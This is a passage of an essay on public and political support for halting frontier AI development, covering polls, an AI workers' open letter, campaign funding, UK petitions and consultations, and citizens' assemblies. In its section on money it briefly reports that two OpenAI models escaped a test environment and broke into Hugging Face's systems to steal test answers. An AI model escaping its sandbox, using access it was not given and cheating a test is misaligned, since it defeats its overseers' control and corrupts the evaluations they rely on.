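| Ada Lovelace Institute, Britain, per Real Media | AI development should put fairness, safety and social benefit ahead of economic gain, speed and international competition | About 90% |
| ControlAI and YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Preventing AI from exceeding human capabilities is crucial | 74% |
| ControlAI and YouGov, Britain, 2023 | A global ban on AI smarter than humans | 60% |
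| AP-NORC, United States, 2026, per Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 64% |
| Future of Life Institute, United States, 2025 | Superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it | 64% |
| Rethink Priorities, United States, 2023 | A pause on AI research | 51% |

The two ControlAI results reported in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) are the most instructive pair, because they come from the same poll. Preventing AI from exceeding human abilities and banning AI smarter than humans are nearly the same policy, yet support for the ban was 14 points lower. At least 14% of respondents must therefore have supported prevention but not a ban. Some may have doubted that a global ban would work, and others may just have disliked the word "ban".

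In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults, 64% either would allow superhuman AI only once it was proved safe or never wanted it. These two groups would disagree as soon as a developer produced a convincing safety case, so the figure is a less direct endorsement of the institute's own statement than it appears. AP-NORC reported the same percentage, but it asked a different question, so the match is a coincidence.

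Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51% in favour of a pause and 25% against. YouGov had asked Americans about the same idea in several ways that spring and found support of around 60%. A gap of that size between competent pollsters is normal on a subject most people have seldom thought about. The gap matters here because it could reduce a comfortable majority to a bare one.

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for restrictions, and whoever commissions a poll usually has a say in the questions. This does not make their figures false, but a minister should read the questionnaire before the press release. The 90% figure deserves the most scepticism, even though it comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. The Institute had no need to slant the question to get that result, because hardly anyone will tell an interviewer that speed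 matters more than safety. People can also put safety first and still want AI development to continue, as AI companies say they do.

### How much people care

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. At least three in ten must therefore have rated both human control and innovation highly. They may see no conflict between the two, but a halt would force them to choose.

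Ratings like these are a poor guide to how AI ranks among voters' concerns, because a respondent can call every item on a list extremely important and then vote entirely on prices or immigration. Asking people to name the most important problem facing the country is a better test, since they have to choose one. The AP-NORC ratings compare aims within AI policy and don't measure whether AI policy would decide anyone's vote.

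The evidence is slight and mixed. Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections, so AI was affecting some election campaigns. But people who oppose a local data centre may be more worried about electricity bills than about superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A pause on training larger models might do little for him, since companies could keep deploying their existing systems.

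Voters who do care intensely have no obvious party to reward. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said they could trust neither. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Republicans could lose votes over this, or the disapproval could come mostly from people who already disliked the president. Wide support for a halt could have almost no effect on an election if both parties avoided the subject.

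### Support from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. By 2 August the number of signatories had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

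ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), went further than the employees' letter. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried about AI systems taking over AI research and improving faster than people could understand or control. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

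The careful wording let people with different views sign. Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their explanations in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival required companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and should prepare for either. A third OpenAI employee supported the letter but was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. PauseAI could fairly quote Gao as an ally, but it could not claim the support of all 1,324 signatories.

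The signatories were also a small minority of the staff at their companies. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, compared early signatures with the number of staff listed on LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8% had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. These percentages probably understate support among researchers, because LinkedIn also lists lawyers and salespeople, and many employees may never have seen the letter. But signing was easier at some companies than others. Employees at Anthropic risked little by signing, because the chief executive had signed and the company endorsed the text.

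Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the letter played down the danger. He objected to its opening promise of a "dramatically better future", which he compared to engineers praising the commute over a bridge that might collapse. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was soft but thought stronger language would have lost signatures. Both may be right, but the compromise makes the letter harder to use as a measure of opinion, because when vague wording attracts more signatures, it is harder to tell from each one what the signer wants.

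The letter is better evidence about risk than about public opinion. Its signatories know the technology well, and many would lose money if development slowed. Their support shows that concern is not limited to outsiders and people with no technical knowledge. However, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that fears falling behind has an interest in rules that also restrain its rivals, and may have more influence over those rules if it helps to propose them. The warning could still be sincere, but lawmakers should ask for the evidence behind it rather than rely on who signed it.

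### Money and the charge of manufactured panic

Eastman, writing for the conservative American website Legal Insurrection, described the September protests as manufactured panic. The T-shirts and marching robots in her headline show that somebody planned the protests, as somebody does for almost every demonstration. The more serious accusation is that the fear would barely exist if wealthy donors had not paid people to spread it.

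PauseAI UK employs a few staff and wants to hire more. If Miller is right that turnout follows organisers' work, donations probably make its marches bigger. Rich donors have supported parts of the wider movement. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Pull the Plug asks the public for donations on its home page, *Let People Control AI*, and says "a small group of ordinary people" set it up. A large gift to one organisation does not show who funds the others.

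The theory does not easily explain the poll or the timing. AP-NORC chose whom to interview, so no donor could fill the sample with supporters. Campaigns can still influence what the public thinks, and ControlAI was already advertising in London in 2023. But the surge of interest in 2026 followed events that no campaign controlled. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Campaigners publicised the incident and interpreted it in the most alarming way.

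The campaigns' opponents also have money. Leading the Future, an American political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If donations discredited an argument, they would discredit the case against regulation too. Wealthy backers on either side are a reason to check claims carefully and to look for views that nobody is funding.

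Disclosure rules make it difficult to check who funds the campaigns and how much they spend. In the United States, anyone can read non-profits' annual returns, but most non-profits may leave their donors' names out of the public version. Companies and campaign groups that lobby federal officials above certain thresholds must report their spending every quarter. The reports list the subjects of the lobbying but do not divide the spending between them, so a technology company's total may cover tax and privacy as well as AI. They also leave out most of what an organisation spends on persuading the public. Funds like Leading the Future must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor may be a non-profit that keeps its backers private.

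Britain requires less disclosure. Campaign groups generally do not have to name their donors unless they spend enough on election campaigning to register with the Electoral Commission. The statutory register of lobbyists covers consultants who approach ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. It does not cover companies' own lobbyists or meetings with backbench MPs, whom ControlAI has spent much of its time briefing. Ministers publish lists of their outside meetings, usually with only a few words about the subject. A select committee could fill part of this gap by asking every witness on AI, whether from a campaign or a company, to declare any large funders.

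### What officials can infer

A minister who sees a few hundred people protesting outside Downing Street can infer that few people are willing to give up a Saturday for this cause and that mass protest is unlikely soon, but not that everyone who stayed at home is content. She also cannot rely on the American poll to gauge British opinion, because Britain has a different government and few frontier developers of its own. The British poll on a ban dates from 2023, before most of the events that changed the debate.

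American legislators have more evidence, because the AP-NORC result shows that concern about the pace of AI is a mainstream view. A committee would be badly wrong to treat it as a fringe anxiety. Defenders of the current pace do not represent most adults, only 27% of whom think it is about right. PauseAI can truthfully say that most Americans share its worry, but not that they have endorsed a training ban, a treaty or an inspection agency, because AP-NORC reported no result on any of these.

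To test support for the campaigns' demand, pollsters would need to describe a specific halt, including how long it would last, what would end it and which benefits it might delay. They would tell a random half of the sample that China had agreed to stop and the other half that it had not. They would also ask respondents to rank AI against the other issues that decide their vote. If support held up in both halves, a legislature would have good grounds to say that the public wanted a halt. If support collapsed among those told that China had not agreed, the 64% who think AI is moving too fast would give the legislature a mandate to negotiate with Beijing, but only a weak one to stop alone.

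## What happens to a demand for a halt in a petition, consultation or hearing?

The easiest way to put a demand for a halt to the British government is a petition on Parliament's website. One British citizen or UK resident writes it, five people support it, and staff check it against UK Parliament's *Standards for petitions*. AI petitions have failed on two of the rules, which require a petition to ask for a specific action and to concern a matter for which the government or the House of Commons is directly responsible.

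### Petitions on AI

Staff at UK Parliament's petitions site rejected the petition *Call for international halt to Artificial General Intelligence research* because they could not tell what action it was asking the government or Parliament to take. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The petition warned that AGI might become uncontrollable and said "we must consider halting" its development, but did not specify any action for ministers to take. In March 2026 staff rejected another petition, *Prioritise AI safety in response to the clear catastrophic and existential risks*, which had 13 signatures, for the same reason.

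Other refusals are harder to defend. UK Parliament staff rejected *Hold a Commons debate*, a petition for MPs to debate whether Britain should have a statutory AI law. They wanted to know what the law should cover, although a debate is itself a specific action. Before the 2024 election, they had also rejected *Invite impartial experts to brief parliament on existential risk from AI*, explaining that individual parliamentarians decide who briefs them, so the matter was not one for the government or Parliament.

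Staff have accepted bolder demands when petitioners gave ministers a task. *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology*, a 2023 petition archived by Parallel Parliament, asked the government to seek a worldwide moratorium until safety research caught up. Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence* asked ministers to pursue an international agreement. Birkett's *Ban AI until there is an international framework for its use* (2025) asked Parliament to outlaw every AI platform in the meantime, and UK Parliament's *Ban all use of AI in the UK* set no end date. Staff also accepted the petition for a binding citizens' assembly.

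Three petitions on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, have done much better. Lidstone's *Ban the construction of new AI data centres* would stop even data centres that already have approval. Cottle-Hunkin's *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS* would pause approvals for data centres and large battery sites outside the government's designated AI Growth Zones. Pownall's *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres* calls for a consultation that could consider a halt.

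| Demand | Signatures | Government's reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global moratorium on AI development | 145 at closing, December 2023 | None | Parallel Parliament |
| Ban on AI until countries agree a framework | 243 at closing, November 2025 | None | Birkett |
| Binding citizens' assembly on AI | 85 at closing | None | UK Parliament |
| Ban on all use of AI in the UK | 868 at closing, August 2026 | None | UK Parliament |
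| Global ban on superintelligence | 63 in June 2026 | None at that point | Woolley |
| Ban on new data centres | 14,060, still open | Refusal | Lidstone |
| Consultation on data centres | 28,882 in November 2026 | Due | Pownall |
| Moratorium on data centres outside growth zones | 44,825 in December 2026 | Refusal | Cottle-Hunkin |

The five petitions about AI itself had about 1,400 signatures between them, a seventh of what a single petition needs for a government reply. Pownall's petition passed 10,000 within three days. Yet YouGov's 2023 poll found a majority in Britain for a global ban. Signatures also depend on who promotes a petition and on whether people feel the problem is near them, as those living close to a data centre may. Data Centre Review's *Petition calls for moratorium on data centres, BESS outside AI Growth Zones* reported that a petition by Cheryl Cottle-Hunkin, a Liberal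 Democrat councillor in rural Devon, gained more than 7,500 signatures in its first week. PauseAI UK had a rush of sign-ups in September 2026 and could probably get a petition past 10,000 if it tried.

UK Parliament staff will not accept a petition that calls for the same action as one already open, and they told one opponent of data centres to sign Lidstone's instead. Petitions stay open for six months, so a badly worded demand with a few dozen signatures can block a better one for that long. Publication can also be slow. *Convene relevant parties to seek agreement on international regulation of AI* (Bradley, 2026) had enough initial supporters within an hour on 5 August, but did not open for signature until 8 September. Most of the public alarm about a particular incident could fade in those five weeks, before a campaign could use it.

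The Petitions Committee has discretion beyond the two signature thresholds. According to UK Parliament's *How petitions work*, this group of up to 11 backbench MPs can take evidence from a petitioner, press the government for action, ask another committee to investigate, or put forward a petition for debate before it reaches 100,000 signatures. It can also decline to schedule a debate if MPs have discussed the subject recently. A campaign with a few thousand signatures and a well-informed spokesperson might do better to ask the committee to take evidence than to spend months collecting the remaining signatures. Petitions on websites other than Parliament's do not count.

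### A consultation on how to proceed

When the government refused Lidstone's ban, it encouraged people to respond to a consultation on data centres that was already open. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) seeks views on a document that will guide planning inspectors and ministers when they consider applications for the largest projects in England. Someone who wants no more data centres can respond, but she would be commenting on how to assess applications that she thinks should not be made at all.

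A consultation's remit consists of its questions and the limits on what officials will consider. Officials can exclude a halt, without banning anyone from mentioning it, by asking questions that "don't build it" does not answer, such as which safeguards a project needs or how developers should test their models. The department says responses will be most useful if they address its questions directly, though it welcomes further comments. It may also use AI to analyse and summarise responses. A summary organised around the questions, whether written by a person or by AI, could easily reduce the demand for a halt to a line under "other issues".

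Officials sometimes state openly what a consultation will not reconsider. The UK Government's *draft NPS for fusion EN 8 consultation document* (2026) says it will not reopen the question of whether fusion needs its own policy statement. This is reasonable if people had a fair chance to argue about that question earlier, because no government could build anything if every consultation reopened earlier decisions. But when PauseAI made its complaint, there had been no earlier stage for frontier AI. If ministers now began by asking how companies should test frontier models, they would have skipped the stage at which people could argue for a pause.

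Industry may also help shape a proposal before anyone else sees it. In Foxglove's *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact* (2026), campaign groups told the technology secretary in February that tech companies had already engaged with the government. Consultation on the draft did not open until October. Early talks with companies are normal, and officials need to know how much power a data centre uses. But critics who are consulted only after the drafting have to argue against a text that companies may have influenced.

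Timing matters especially in planning, because the Planning Act 2008 lets ministers deciding on an individual project disregard objections to the merits of a national policy statement. A resident who waits until someone proposes a data centre near her home may find that she can no longer argue that the country does not need it.

MPs have invited evidence on a wider question. The first question in UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026) is whether the draft makes a clear, evidence-based case that England needs these projects, and an opponent can answer that it does not. The committee also asks how well the government has consulted. It published its questions on 4 December and wants evidence by 21 December, which gives a volunteer group 17 days to write a submission that a company's policy staff could produce much faster.

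### What English law requires

English judges apply four tests of fairness to public consultations, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. The barrister Stephen Sedley proposed them, the judge adopted them, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. They apply only when a public body consults. Ministers must consult only if a statute requires it, they have promised to, or an established practice makes it unfair not to. PauseAI's complaint was therefore political, since showing that no consultation had taken place would not have been enough to win in court.

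A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage. Ministers can favour one option, but they cannot have already decided. If a minister promised companies there would never be a pause, and then opened a consultation on AI testing that presented a pause as an option, the consultation would look vulnerable to legal challenge. The minister would have a better defence if the consultation offered only a choice between tests, because courts allow governments a good deal of freedom in deciding what to consult about.

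That freedom has limits, as the 2014 case showed. The London borough of Haringey had lost some of the central funding that reduced poorer residents' council tax, and it consulted on making them pay more. Its consultation letter implied that there was no real alternative. The Supreme Court held that the council should have mentioned alternatives, such as raising council tax, cutting services or using its reserves, and briefly explained why it had rejected them. A campaign could use this argument if ministers presented testing as the only possible response to the dangers of frontier AI. The case would be hard to win, because Haringey's duty to consult came from a statute intended to secure public participation, but ministers could easily add a sentence explaining why they had ruled out a pause.

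The body must also give people enough information to respond intelligently. For a road scheme, that might mean a map and traffic forecasts. In frontier AI, companies hold much of the evidence, including test results and plans for future models. Ministers cannot publish evidence they don't have, and may withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. But if they rejected a pause because of secret test results, respondents would need at least an outline of what the tests measured.

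People then need enough time to respond. The data centre consultation runs for just over ten weeks, including Christmas, though the department added the list of questions six days after it opened. Ten weeks is ample for most subjects, but in frontier AI a developer could release a stronger model halfway through and make the consultation paper out of date. It would be better to extend the deadline or issue a supplement than to shorten the consultation, which would mostly hurt volunteers.

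Finally, the body must conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides. A court would look for evidence that the minister knew the main arguments and considered them. A fair summary by officials is enough, but one that left out the demand for a pause might not be. A successful challenge usually only forces the government to consult again, as happened after Greenpeace won a case over nuclear power in 2007. The principles do not bind the MPs examining the data centre policy, because courts do not review Parliament's own proceedings.

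### Should officials count responses or weigh them?

Campaigns often write a response for their supporters to send in. American agencies have long dealt with these, because anyone can comment on a proposed federal regulation. They usually group identical comments, note how many arrived and answer the argument once. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, suggested in 2021 that they could publish a single example from each set of identical comments. A federal appeals court observed in 1987 that commenters do not win a rulemaking just by being in the majority.

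The strongest practical reason for this approach is that the number of submissions is easy to fake. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, and one college student had used software to submit 7.7 million against it. Software that groups comments can catch identical letters, but today's AI models can write a million letters that are all worded differently.

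Even if every sender is real, 50,000 copies of a letter contain one argument, so an agency looking for dangers it has overlooked will learn as much from the first copy as from the rest. If it wants to know how many people object, it should not count the letters as votes. It needs a random sample, since nobody knows how many supporters of its plan never heard about the consultation. Officials should still publish the number of letters rather than discard them as spam. The number shows that a campaign could persuade that many people to act, which might justify commissioning a survey or holding a public hearing.

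Two AI consultations that opened within two months of each other show how much depends on what a consultation asks. In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. President Trump had already ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and the request sought actions to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". More than 10,000 comments arrived by mid-March. OpenAI and Google asked for national rules to replace state ones and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Many writers and artists opposed the copyright request. The Future of Life Institute proposed a moratorium on systems that might escape human control.

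The White House published the comments but no official breakdown of how many people took each side. The plan appeared in July and favoured deregulation and faster construction of data centres. It also backed research on making AI systems easier to understand and control, but it contained no moratorium. People could submit demands for a halt, but officials did not have to address them in the plan or explain why it contained no moratorium, because the duty to answer significant comments covers proposed regulations and this was only a request for information.

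The British government consulted on copyright and AI from December 2024 to February 2025. It offered four options: leave the law alone, require developers to obtain licences in all cases, let them train on any lawfully available work, or let them do so unless the owner opted out. Ministers preferred the opt-out. The consultation received more than 11,500 responses. Among people who used the online form, 88% chose compulsory licensing, 7% no change and 3% the opt-out. Musicians, authors and newspapers had campaigned hard, so the respondents were not a representative sample of the public.

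Ministers did not adopt the majority's choice, but by March 2026 they had abandoned their preference for the opt-out. The responses were not the only reason, because the House of Lords had repeatedly voted against the government on the issue in 2025 and the creative industries are an important part of the economy. It helped that the consultation form listed the majority's choice as an option, because officials then had to report how many people chose it and ministers had to explain what they would do instead.

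Creators have found it harder to win a new law than to stop a minister's plan. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law that would make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. It gathered 10,463 signatures, and the government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review. A minister can stop a plan just by dropping it, but a halt to frontier training would require ministers to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. A campaign for a halt should therefore not expect even an overwhelming consultation response to achieve as much as it did for the creators.

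### A debate open to everyone

The British government has held one very large public debate about whether to proceed with a controversial technology. "GM Nation?" took place in the summer of 2003, when ministers were deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops commercially. A board independent of government, chaired by the lawyer Malcolm Grant, ran the debate. The organisers first held workshops where members of the public discussed what the issues were, so participants in the debate could question who would profit from the crops and whether anyone needed them, as well as the scientific risks.

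Six large meetings launched the debate. Councils and national organisations hosted about 40 more, and local groups arranged several hundred, for a total of around 675. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, on paper or online, and the organisers received about 37,000 completed questionnaires. As a check on the open meetings, they also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. These people met twice in small groups, two weeks apart, so that they could look into the subject in between.

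About 54% of questionnaire respondents did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances, and 86% were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food. People in the small groups were much less certain at first and more willing to see possible benefits, for medicine or for poor countries, though many became more worried about the risks as they learned more. A separate survey of the British public that year, by researchers evaluating the debate, found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% were neither for nor against.

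The survey and the questionnaire used different questions, so one cannot simply subtract 36 from 54 or 86. The broad contrast is still convincing. People who came forward were far more likely to have firm views, and the debate's own report made the country look more decided than it was. But opponents also outnumbered supporters in the survey, by nearly three to one. A minister would therefore have been wrong to dismiss the meetings as a gathering of activists, because the wider public leaned the same way, but also wrong to take the questionnaires literally, because they overstated how far it leaned.

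The board also reported that people's attitudes hardened the more they engaged with the subject. The evaluators doubted this because 77 people meeting twice was weak evidence for a claim about the whole population. They also criticised the tight timetable and budget. The debate finished before scientists published the results of large field trials, so participants could not discuss the best new evidence on how the crops affected wildlife.

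In March 2004 the government rejected the blanket ban on GM crops that opponents had asked for and said it would decide crop by crop. It turned down GM beet and oilseed rape because of the field trial results, and approved one variety of maize in principle, with conditions. Bayer, the company behind the maize, withdrew it within weeks because it said the conditions made it uneconomic, and no farmer planted the crop.

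A debate on frontier AI could copy the early workshops, which would let people who want a pause help to frame the questions. It would need a much bigger random sample alongside the open meetings, and the organisers should publish the two sets of results separately. If both the random sample and the people at the open meetings favoured a halt, officials could no longer dismiss the demand as the work of activists. If only the people at the open meetings favoured one, campaigners would have put their arguments on the record, but they could not claim to have shown that the public agreed.

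### Debates through sympathetic members

Campaigners cannot speak in parliamentary debates, but they can help MPs who do. On 10 December 2025 the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber for MPs. He thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for their help and urged colleagues to read the organisation's briefing. Another MP noticed people from ControlAI in the public gallery (official record, republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025).

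Mohamed spoke at length about extinction and loss of control, then asked for an AI bill and perhaps a dedicated select committee, but not a pause. Of the 12 backbenchers who made speeches after him, only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, called for a ban. He wanted a global prohibition on superintelligence until people could understand and control it, and thought Britain could bring the United States and China together to discuss it. Shockat Adam said the question was not whether to halt AI's progress. Members had three minutes each, and also raised sign language, chatbots that advise children, stolen novels and the pay AI suggests for women.

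A sympathetic member acts independently and has other concerns, so may soften a campaign's demand or leave it out. But a member's speech does make opponents respond in public. The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, argued that it would be naive to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI, and PauseAI could prepare an answer to that. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, was less helpful. He acknowledged Lake's speech by saying that Britain was working closely with allies on security, but did not mention the proposed prohibition. He declined to speculate about legislation, but said he would keep Parliament updated on the timing of any consultation beforehand.

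MPs cannot vote on the substance of a Westminster Hall debate. This one ended with a resolution that the House had considered AI safety, which took no position on a halt. Most debates on petitions take place there too, so a petition with 100,000 signatures would usually earn its supporters a similar debate, lasting 90 minutes or a few hours. This debate was a hearing only in a weak sense, because nobody had to question a campaigner, examine the evidence or write a report. MPs did learn about the case for a halt, and might act on it later.

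The Lords debate on 8 January 2026 was shorter, at 52 minutes, but much more focused. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer who had prepared his speech with ControlAI's support, asked the government to publicly recognise that superintelligence could cause human extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Lord Goldsmith also supported a prohibition until scientists knew how to control such systems, and suggested that data centres might need emergency shutdown mechanisms. Baroness Cass agreed with nearly everything Fairfax said, but thought his estimate of five years to act was optimistic.

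Baroness Bennett of the Green Party doubted that current methods would lead to human-level intelligence, and was more worried about depending on computers that fail when the power goes out. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted an inquiry like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on human fertilisation and embryology from 1982 to 1984. Warnock's inquiry produced a rule, which lasted for 40 years, that scientists could not keep embryos for research beyond 14 days. Harding argued that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, studies what AI can do, but that someone also needs to decide what it should do. Such an inquiry could hear the case for a halt without deciding in advance whether to recommend one.

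Lord Leong, replying for the government, described the institute's work and said that the country needed "evidence-based foresight". He accepted that nobody could be sure how AI would develop. He did not say whether the government would do any of the three things Fairfax had asked for, and he did not take up Harding's inquiry. His closest remark to an answer was that safety "is not about stopping progress". He promised to write to members whose questions he had not reached. Ministers often do this in crowded debates, but it means others cannot challenge the answers during the debate.

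The demand came up in the Lords again three weeks later, this time as a call for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reported that a minister dismissed it on the grounds that Britain could best protect itself from future harm by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI. Campaigners would dispute this argument, but they could respond to it.

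## How can a citizens' assembly hear organised campaigners?

In January 2026, a minister dismissed a call for a moratorium in one sentence in the House of Lords. Members of a citizens' assembly would have several weekends to examine the same demand and could question the people making it. But campaigners who succeed in getting an assembly on AI will almost certainly not be members of it, because organisers choose members by lot and PauseAI UK has only about a hundred regulars in a country with more than 50 million adults.

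Reserving seats for campaigners would defeat the purpose of the lottery. If ten of 50 members came from PauseAI and another ten from AI companies, people would read the final vote as a measure of how well each side had bargained for seats. Kahane, Loptson and colleagues (2013), in *Stakeholder and Citizen Roles in Public Deliberation*, add that a group's representative answers to its members and may not be free to give way to a better argument.

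They also see a weakness in lay members, who are new to the subject and depend on the organisers for their briefing papers, experts and timetable. These members can miss a slanted question that an experienced campaigner would spot, so an assembly that excludes campaigners altogether is easier to mislead.

The political scientists Carolyn Hendriks, John Dryzek and Christian Hunold compared forums of partisans with forums of non-partisans in *Turning Up the Heat* (2007). Their main cases, both from German disputes over biotechnology, were a citizens' conference of lay people on genetic diagnosis and a dialogue on genetically modified crops between organisations that already had positions. They asked how well the participants deliberated, whether outsiders accepted the forum as legitimate, and whether it affected policy.

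The lay people deliberated better, but their forum had trouble winning acceptance from outsiders and influencing policy. Hendriks and her co-authors found that the partisan forum could also run into serious trouble with legitimacy and influence, even with powerful organisations taking part. Two forums on different subjects can't establish a general rule, but the German cases offer little reason to expect that a deal would last if a ministry put PauseAI and Google DeepMind in a room together to negotiate one. The ministry would probably do better to have both organisations argue in front of lay members, and then let the lay members write the recommendations.

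### Roles without a seat

A campaign can influence a citizens' assembly most by proposing the question it considers. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, residents can suggest a topic for an assembly if they collect 100 signatures. A standing council of 24 former assembly members, chosen by lot, then decides which topics to take up. A rule like this could put a proposed halt to frontier AI development on the agenda even if ministers preferred to avoid it. A campaign may word its question to favour its own side, so somebody else should write the final version.

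It matters that a citizens' assembly meets early. According to Kahane and colleagues, governments that involve both organised groups and lay people usually bring in the organised groups first. In Edmonton, Canada, about 250 people, including representatives of business, environmental and community organisations, helped to shape an environmental plan at workshops in 2010. The city council adopted the plan the following year. In 2012, 56 residents spent six days advising on its energy and climate chapter, but carbon neutrality was already the city's goal. If a government followed the same order with AI, companies and campaigns would debate whether to halt development, and residents would be consulted only later, on details such as inspection schedules.

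Campaigners can also sit on an oversight board, which checks the briefing papers and the design of the process. There they can object to misleading material before assembly members read it. The organisers benefit too, because a group that approved the papers will find it harder to call them biased after losing the vote. Co-optation, in which a campaign gains a seat or recognition but loses its independence or its demand, is most likely here. Boards can also produce bland papers. If every board member had a veto, an AI company could strike out a paragraph on extinction, PauseAI could strike out one that called extinction far-fetched, and the assembly would learn about neither view. A better rule would let any board member attach a short dissent to a paper but not block it.

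Some groups go further and help run the forum. A large environmental organisation and a finance company sponsored the Australian part of World Wide Views on Global Warming, an international series of citizen forums. Two sponsors with different interests offer some protection against bias, though a small campaign could hardly match what a technology company would pay.

Each side should choose its own witnesses. If the organisers chose, they might, even with good intentions, pick the most alarming speaker for a halt or the most complacent speaker against one. Campaigns and companies can abuse this right by nominating a sympathetic academic as a neutral expert, so every witness should declare funding and affiliations. Members should also be able to call extra witnesses when they think something is missing.

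Campaigns are most often given the role of presenting evidence, and a group can abuse that role by refusing to turn up. In February 2001 a research institute in Sydney ran a citizens' jury of 11 people, who met for three days to consider whether New South Wales should require a deposit on drinks containers. Environmental groups and local councils favoured the deposit, while drinks and packaging companies opposed it. *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups* (Hendriks 2002) describes the case, drawing on Hendriks's experience of managing the social research. After four increasingly hostile meetings with the organisers, the companies lobbied the state premier and the environment minister, and withdrew a week before the jury met.

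After the companies left, the organisers worried that the jury would hear only one side, so they stopped all the other groups, including the companies' opponents, from presenting. Officials and academics described the various positions instead, and the jurors were frustrated that they could not question the groups directly. The companies had expected the jurors to treat them as villains, but several jurors were in business, and the final recommendations took commercial concerns into account.

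An assembly on AI could avoid this by announcing at the start that everyone who wants to speak will be heard, and that staff will read out the published case of any side that withdraws. Otherwise, OpenAI could prevent PauseAI from addressing the members by refusing to attend. Not every group behaves as the Sydney companies did. Hendriks's *When the forum meets interest politics* examined four forums and found responses ranging from cooperation to disruption. Groups were most likely to support a forum when they had something to gain from it.

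Observers watch the proceedings without speaking and can tell their supporters whether the facilitators were fair, which may matter a good deal to people who suspect the process is rigged. They could also lobby members in the corridor, so organisers should forbid contact during sittings and give each side the same number of observer places. Most assemblies keep small-group discussions private, since members may not voice half-formed thoughts in front of someone from a campaign or a company.

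Once the assembly has reported, its members go back to their jobs, and few have the means to keep pressing for their recommendations. Campaigns have the means, but they can quote the one recommendation they like and ignore the rest. Hendriks suggests that groups meet the members after the recommendations come out, to say what they learned and whether anything has changed for them. Meeting the people who wrote the report would also make it more awkward for groups to misrepresent it.

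None of these roles requires a campaign to stop protesting. Polletta (2011), in *Social Movements in an Age of Participation*, thinks movements are probably best served by moving in and out of official forums as it suits them, but that this is hard to sustain. Before accepting a role, a campaign could make this easier by getting the assembly's organisers to agree in writing that it may criticise the process in public at any time.

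### How Ireland's assembly heard both sides

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly is the best-known case of an assembly hearing opposed campaigns. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 people met over five weekends to consider the Eighth Amendment, which gave the unborn a constitutional right to life equal to the mother's. A polling company had recruited them to match the census on age, gender, social class and region. Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, chaired the assembly.

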